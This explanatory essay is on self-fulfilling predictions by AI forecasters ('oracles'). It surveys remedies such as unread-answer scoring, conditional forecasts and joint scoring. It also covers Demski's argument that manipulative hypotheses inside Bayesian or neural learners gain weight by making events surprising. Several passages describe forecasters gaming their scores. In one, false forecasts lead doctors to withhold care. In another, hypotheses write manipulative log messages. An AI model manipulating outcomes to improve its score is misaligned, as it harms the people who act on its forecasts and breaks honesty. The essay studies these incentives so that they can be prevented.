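Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed scoring an Oracle only on answers that nobody has read. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, an earlier post by Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, describes how this could work. The system hides a small random share of its answers until the events are over, and it learns only from those. Since a hidden answer can't affect the event, training doesn't reward influencing events. In the intensive care example, the machine would learn to answer 90%. This would be wrong for patients whose doctors read it, but doctors could use it to see who needs extra care.

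The method is slow and inefficient because the machine learns nothing from most of its answers. If the makers hide an answer, users may ask the question again in different words and act on the second answer. Having Oracles at two companies could also undermine the method. Each Oracle would predict as if nobody read its own answer but people did read the other's, so their answers would be consistent only at a fixed point.

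Another remedy is to forecast the outcome under each possible action. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a Covid forecast that leads a government to impose social distancing, which then prevents the predicted cases. No single forecast is correct in this case, but a pair can be, such as "many cases without distancing, few with it". This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action.

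A correct pair of forecasts exists, but ordinary scoring may not reward it. Only one action happens, so a false forecast about the other is not penalized. In the intensive care unit, the machine could correctly forecast a 90% risk of death without extra care and falsely forecast an even higher risk with it. The doctors would then withhold the care, and the machine would get a better score, because a 90% risk is less uncertain than the 20% risk with care.

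Boeken and colleagues suggest scoring only the gap between the forecast and the true probability, which removes the reward for making events predictable. For squared error, that means scoring only the squared gap, (p − q)². Estimating it requires at least two independent yes-or-no outcomes under the same forecast. A hospital with many similar patients might have these, but an election produces only one outcome.

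Hudson proposes using two or more predictors and giving each one its own score minus the average score of the others. Making the outcome easier to predict helps all of them equally, so the benefit cancels out. For each action, the decision-maker relies on the most favorable forecast, then takes the action that looks best. If one predictor gives a false forecast for the extra care, another can gain by forecasting the true 20%, because the doctors then give the care and the false forecast gets the lower score. Hudson proved that the decision-maker takes the best action in every equilibrium, and that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule can guarantee this.

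The proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. Hudson also tested joint scoring in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, in which training could take into account how a forecast affected the decision. Ordinary models steered the decision toward predictable actions, and their forecasts across all the actions became less accurate. Models trained on the joint score kept improving, and so did the decisions. Joint scoring also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it. Joint scoring has the best support of these remedies, but nobody has shown that it works when the predictors have very different information.

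### How developers train current forecasters

Developers usually train forecasting models on events that are already over. Mantic, a forecasting company, reported in March 2026 that it had trained a language model on about 10,000 questions about whether something would happen by a certain date. The events took place after the model's original training data ended, so the developers knew the answers but the model didn't. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian et al., 2026) describes an agent trained on more than 2,100 settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with its searches restricted to information from before each question's cutoff. Both projects used policy gradients and squared error, a combination that would reward exaggeration if the forecasts could affect the events, but they can't because the events have already happened.

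*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang et al., 2026) came closer to Predict-O-Matic by training models on live events. Each evening the models forecast events that will be settled the next day, such as the high temperature in Dallas, and the system stores the forecasts until it can score them. A stored forecast has no effect on the event unless someone acts on it.

All three groups also use a training method that may offer some accidental protection. It generates several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the set's average. If one answer influenced the event, the others would face the same outcome and share the benefit. The advantage would nearly cancel out when the answers were close together, for the same reason as in Hudson's joint scoring, but not if each answer went to a different customer and was scored on a different outcome.

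In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning in which another model grades the forecaster's research and reasoning. They left outcomes out of the reward because outcomes arrive late and can reward lucky guesses, but this also means that the forecaster gains nothing by making its predictions come true. Their best model was still accurate, with a squared error of 0.151 on a live forecasting test, compared with 0.184 for GPT-5.5.

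Once in use, these systems can affect events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots, so people have good reason to act on the bots' predictions. Some people already trade on AI forecasts. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Trading on that scale can move prices on prediction markets, which Han and colleagues let their models consult while forecasting. If developers later train on events that earlier forecasts influenced, their models could drift toward fixed points even though every training question was settled in advance.

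Training on past events also doesn't determine what a capable model will do when it can predict how its answer will affect the outcome. Rubi and Johannes compare a model that reports its honest probabilities with one that maximizes its expected score. The two give the same answers in training, so accuracy on past questions can't show which one a developer has built. They can differ when a forecast of 80% and a forecast of 30% would each make themselves true. The honest model could report either, but the score-maximizing model reports 80% because it leaves less uncertainty. Rubi and Johannes think training is somewhat more likely to produce the honest model because it is simpler.

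## When rival hypotheses gain by making events surprising

Most of the manipulation described so far would make events easier to forecast. The economist in Demski's story worries that a machine resembling a prediction market could instead make them harder to forecast. In February 2020 Demski developed this worry into an argument about Bayes' rule, which weights hypotheses by how well they have predicted past events. A hypothesis gains weight by predicting better than its rivals, whether or not the whole system predicts well, so it can gain by causing an event that only it predicted.

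### Betting on events one can cause

Demski had already described the problem for real markets in *Futarchy Fix*, a post about Robin Hanson's proposal to let prediction markets make government decisions. Suppose a market gives an event a 1% chance, so a share that pays $1 if the event happens costs one cent. Someone who can cause the event turns each cent into a dollar, while someone who can prevent it must risk 99 cents to win one cent. Demski compares them to an assassin and a bodyguard. In any market on how long a public figure will live, a trader can profit by causing that person's death, which is easier than predicting it.

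His proposed fix adds a refundable deposit to bets on unlikely events. The assassin would have to put up 99 cents and would get back $1.98, while the bodyguard could borrow enough to turn one cent into two. Both would double their money, whatever the market price. But honest traders who foresee something unexpected would also earn much less. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, found that a scheme that never rewards harmful actions must, in the worst case, pay out more than one without this protection, by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of forecasters.

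### Bayes' rule as a market

The comparison between markets and Bayes' rule is exact if the traders bet in a particular way. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, studied traders who choose their bets to maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth. The market price is then the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. When an event happens, each trader's wealth changes by the same formula that Bayes' rule applies to a hypothesis:

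new weight = old weight × (hypothesis's probability ÷ system's probability)

Suppose a system has 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses. One gives a 90% chance to an event that it is going to cause, and the others give it 1%. The system's forecast is the weighted average, about 1.1%. If the hypothesis causes three such events in a row, the results are as follows, with losses on the logarithmic rule:

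| Event | System's forecast | System's loss | Hypothesis's weight afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.1% | 4.52 | 8.3% |
| Second | 8.4% | 2.48 | 89.0% |
| Third | 80.2% | 0.22 | 99.9% |

If the hypothesis had not influenced events and the first event had not happened, the system's loss would have been about 0.01. The hypothesis gained weight by making the system's first two forecasts very bad.

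Demski imagines a gene that spreads by releasing a toxic gas, which hurts its carriers slightly less than everyone else. If carriers leave 0.9 surviving offspring each and other organisms leave 0.8, carriers make up a growing share of a shrinking population. Bayes' rule has no equivalent of extinction, because the hypotheses' weights always add up to one, and Demski admitted that borrowing the word was hyperbole.

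### Writing to the logs

In Demski's example, a Bayesian predictor has a large, fixed set of hypotheses. Each hypothesis makes predictions and can also write messages, such as stock tips, in diagnostic logs that people read. The hypotheses influence the world through these messages, and people pay more attention to messages from the more probable hypotheses.

A hypothesis would not gain weight by using its messages to make the world more predictable. If every hypothesis goes from giving the actual outcome 50% to giving it 99%, the system's loss falls from 0.69 to 0.01, but all the weights stay the same. A hypothesis does gain weight if its messages lead people to do something no other hypothesis anticipates. Demski concluded that manipulative hypotheses would eventually dominate the system and make events as hard as possible for it to predict, while still predicting those events themselves.

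A hypothesis with 0.1% of the weight would have few readers at first, but it can gain weight with very little influence. Suppose its messages raise the chance of an event from 1% to 2%, and it forecasts 2% while its rivals forecast 1%. Its weight relative to theirs then grows by about 0.4% per round on average. It would reach half the total weight after roughly 1,800 rounds, or sooner if its growing weight attracted more readers.

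The parasites that undercut manipulation in the two-question example help less here, because writing to the logs doesn't reduce accuracy and a rival shares the benefit only if it also foresees the event. Competition works better in Hudson's joint scoring partly because the predictors there all have the same information, so none can gain by foreseeing an event that the others don't.

### How much harm this can do

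Beygelzimer and colleagues proved that the system's total loss can exceed that of any one hypothesis by at most ln(1/w), where w is that hypothesis's starting weight. This holds even if an adversary chooses the events. With 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses, the limit is about 6.9, and the excess loss from the three events in the table almost reaches it.

This protects the system less than it seems to, because every hypothesis may have a high loss. Suppose there are only two hypotheses and they take turns causing events. Each assigns 90% probability to its own events and 1% to the other's, so each has an average loss of about 2.36 per event. The system can't do better than that in the long run, although assigning 50% to every event would give a loss of only 0.69. A third hypothesis that predicted both kinds of event would soon gain most of the weight, so the damage lasts only while no hypothesis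 predicts the pattern.

The limit also takes the events as given, without comparing them with what would have happened without the manipulation. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, identified this flaw in regret, the standard measure of how much worse a learner does than the best alternative. Suppose a learner's first action brings the maximum loss in every later round. Its regret is zero, because regret is calculated as if the alternatives would have suffered the same losses. They wrote that a learner could keep its regret low by "learning how to make its competitors look bad". They proposed policy regret, which compares the learner with what would have happened if it had followed the alternative from the start. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) applies the same idea to opponents that adapt to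 the learner. Arora and colleagues studied a learner that chooses actions, whereas in Demski's example a single hypothesis inside the learner worsens its rivals' records.

### Objections to the Bayesian argument

One commenter didn't see how a hypothesis could "want" a better score or print anything, since in probability theory a hypothesis is just an event. Demski answered that in an actual system each hypothesis could be a piece of code that does many things. By "want" he meant only that code which happens to manipulate events successfully gains weight, so the influential hypotheses are more likely to be manipulative. This answer applies only if the system's hypotheses include such code. Kosoy's model of Bayesian drift has none, since its learner only estimates one fixed probability.

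Hubinger asked whether the behavior requires a hypothesis that plans it. If a simple one could produce it by accident, by writing random text, he thought this would be a serious problem in its own right. Ofer saw no reason why random text would be rewarded. Hubinger replied that it would be enough for the hypothesis to predict its own text better than its rivals could, but only if the system had to predict the logs themselves. If the text matters only through people's reactions, as in Demski's original example, the hypothesis also has to predict those reactions, which makes it much less likely to succeed by accident.

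Another commenter, Pattern, blamed the problem on a bad implementation, and added that logs exist to make a system transparent, which should help prevent manipulation. Demski asked whether a good implementation would have to do without diagnostic logs, and pointed out that even brains leak information that an EEG can pick up. More importantly, he thought the problem could arise without logs. If people use the predictions to make complicated decisions, hypotheses can gain by influencing those decisions through the predictions themselves.

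Demski admitted that the results are less clear without a side channel. In the example with 1,000 hypotheses, the manipulator moves the system's first forecast only from 1% to about 1.1%, so people would have to react to a tiny change. A commenter, Isnasene, suggested that the machine would favor self-fulfilling predictions that its other strategies rated unlikely. Demski saw problems with this account and remained unsure what would happen. Another suggestion was to choose at random among the 5% of strategies with the best past records. People might then never see a given strategy's forecast, which would make self-fulfilling forecasts riskier.

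### Whether neural networks contain rival hypotheses

Gradient descent adjusts one model instead of weighing many, and Demski warned that this could make a big difference. He suggested that the lottery ticket hypothesis might connect the two approaches. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018), Frankle and Carbin proposed that a large, randomly initialized network contains a much smaller network that could learn the task equally well on its own. To find one, they trained the large network, removed the smallest weights, reset the rest to their starting values and repeated the process. *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* reports that a network for recognizing handwritten digits did almost as well with 3.6% of its weights.

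Demski imagined these smaller networks, or tickets, competing for control like Bayesian hypotheses. In his simplified picture, each ticket has one neuron near the output, and training mainly decides how much the network relies on each. A manipulative ticket could give some bad answers and still do best overall, partly by bringing about situations that the others predict badly.

The arithmetic partly supports this picture. Suppose the forecast is a weighted sum of the tickets' outputs and the loss is squared error. Each ticket's weight then changes in proportion to its output times the network's error. If an event happens, a ticket that signaled it gains 99 times as much weight when the forecast was 1% as when it was 99%. But the same error also changes the other tickets, which, unlike Demski's fixed Bayesian hypotheses, may learn to signal the event next time.

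The analogy also depends on ordinary training finding a good ticket and relying on it, whereas the hypothesis is only that the network contains one. Frankle and Carbin conjectured that training does this, but said they had not shown it experimentally. John Wentworth, in *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found the conjecture implausible because removing weights changes what the remaining ones compute. A ticket might recognize dogs only after the rest of the network is gone, in which case nothing would lead training to favor it beforehand.

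Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, judge that the evidence strongly supports the original hypothesis, although the hypothesis has had little direct practical use. It needs some adjustment for larger networks. According to *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026), tickets in larger networks are more reliable if researchers reset the weights to their values from early in training instead of their initial values. This suggests that some tickets take shape during training.

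Later experiments give mixed support to the idea of rival tickets. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, studied small networks that learn logical formulas. They found that early patterns competed, with training strengthening some and rejecting others, especially where many shared a neuron. But they also found support for Wentworth's objection. One network reached 85.6% accuracy before any retraining when they kept a chosen quarter of its starting weights and removed the rest.

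In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied small networks learning addition on a clock face, where the count starts again after a fixed number. The networks began with many possible circular arrangements of the numbers, and usually only three to five survived. Circles that were stronger at the start were more likely to survive, but one circle could not do the task alone, while three together reached almost zero loss. This is a problem for Demski's analogy, in which each ticket is effectively a hypothesis about all the data, because parts that need one another benefit less from making the others fail.

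*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov, 2026) found no single privileged ticket when pretrained language models were trained further with reinforcement learning. Training only a random 1% of a model's parameters worked as well as training all of them for nearly all of the 20 selections tested, and any two selections had almost no parameters in common. The models had up to 1.5 billion parameters, and the result may not apply to networks trained from scratch.

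Vaniver, another commenter, considered networks that choose their own training examples. Parts of such a network might compete for examples that suit them, even if nobody reads any logs. Vaniver thought this competition would usually be useful, because a part can do unusually well only if it has information the others lack. The competition becomes harmful if the part created the facts behind that information, like someone who wins a trivia contest about a story they wrote. Demski agreed that his argument doesn't apply to training data the network cannot influence. He was more concerned about networks that continue learning in use, including those that developed their own way of learning during training.

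### Training that goes in circles

Even without rival tickets, gradient descent can behave strangely if it doesn't account for one of the ways a network affects its loss. In Demski's example, the loss depends on an output X and, through a side channel, on an internal value Y, but the gradient calculation treats it as depending only on X. When X is high, the loss favors a small gap between X and Y. A small gap favors lowering X, a low X favors a large gap, and a large gap favors raising X again.

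Training can repeat this cycle forever. If the gradient took every influence into account, small enough steps would keep lowering the loss, so the cycle could not continue. Demski called the example extremely artificial, but used it to show that when the gradient overlooks one of a network's influences, the network may not learn to manipulate anything and may instead keep changing without appearing to optimize at all.

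### The duality conjecture

The engineer's claim that Predict-O-Matic might maximize prediction error came from a more general conjecture. Let f(x, y) be the loss, where x is the prediction and y is whatever else the system can influence. Demski conjectured that, under some additional assumptions, rewarding a system for lowering f only through x could give it an incentive to raise f through y.

Suppose the loss is (x − y)² and both values start at 0. One part of the system changes y to 1, which raises the loss to 1, but nothing penalizes it for this. It then gets credit for correcting x to 1. It can earn credit again by changing y back to 0 and correcting x to match, and it can repeat this indefinitely without making the system any more accurate.

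Demski distrusted the conjecture for several reasons. It gives a reason to make the current prediction wrong, but not to choose a y that would make every prediction poor. He thought repeating the process might push events toward complete randomness, but he didn't prove it. A system that lowers the loss through one channel and raises it through another also has no single goal, so he described it as learning to fight with itself. He only guessed at a connection to duality in mathematical optimization.

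His last doubt was whether x and y are separate at all. If Predict-O-Matic can influence the world only by publishing predictions, the same prediction determines both its score and its effect on events. The example requires it to change y while leaving x alone, which it could not do in that case.
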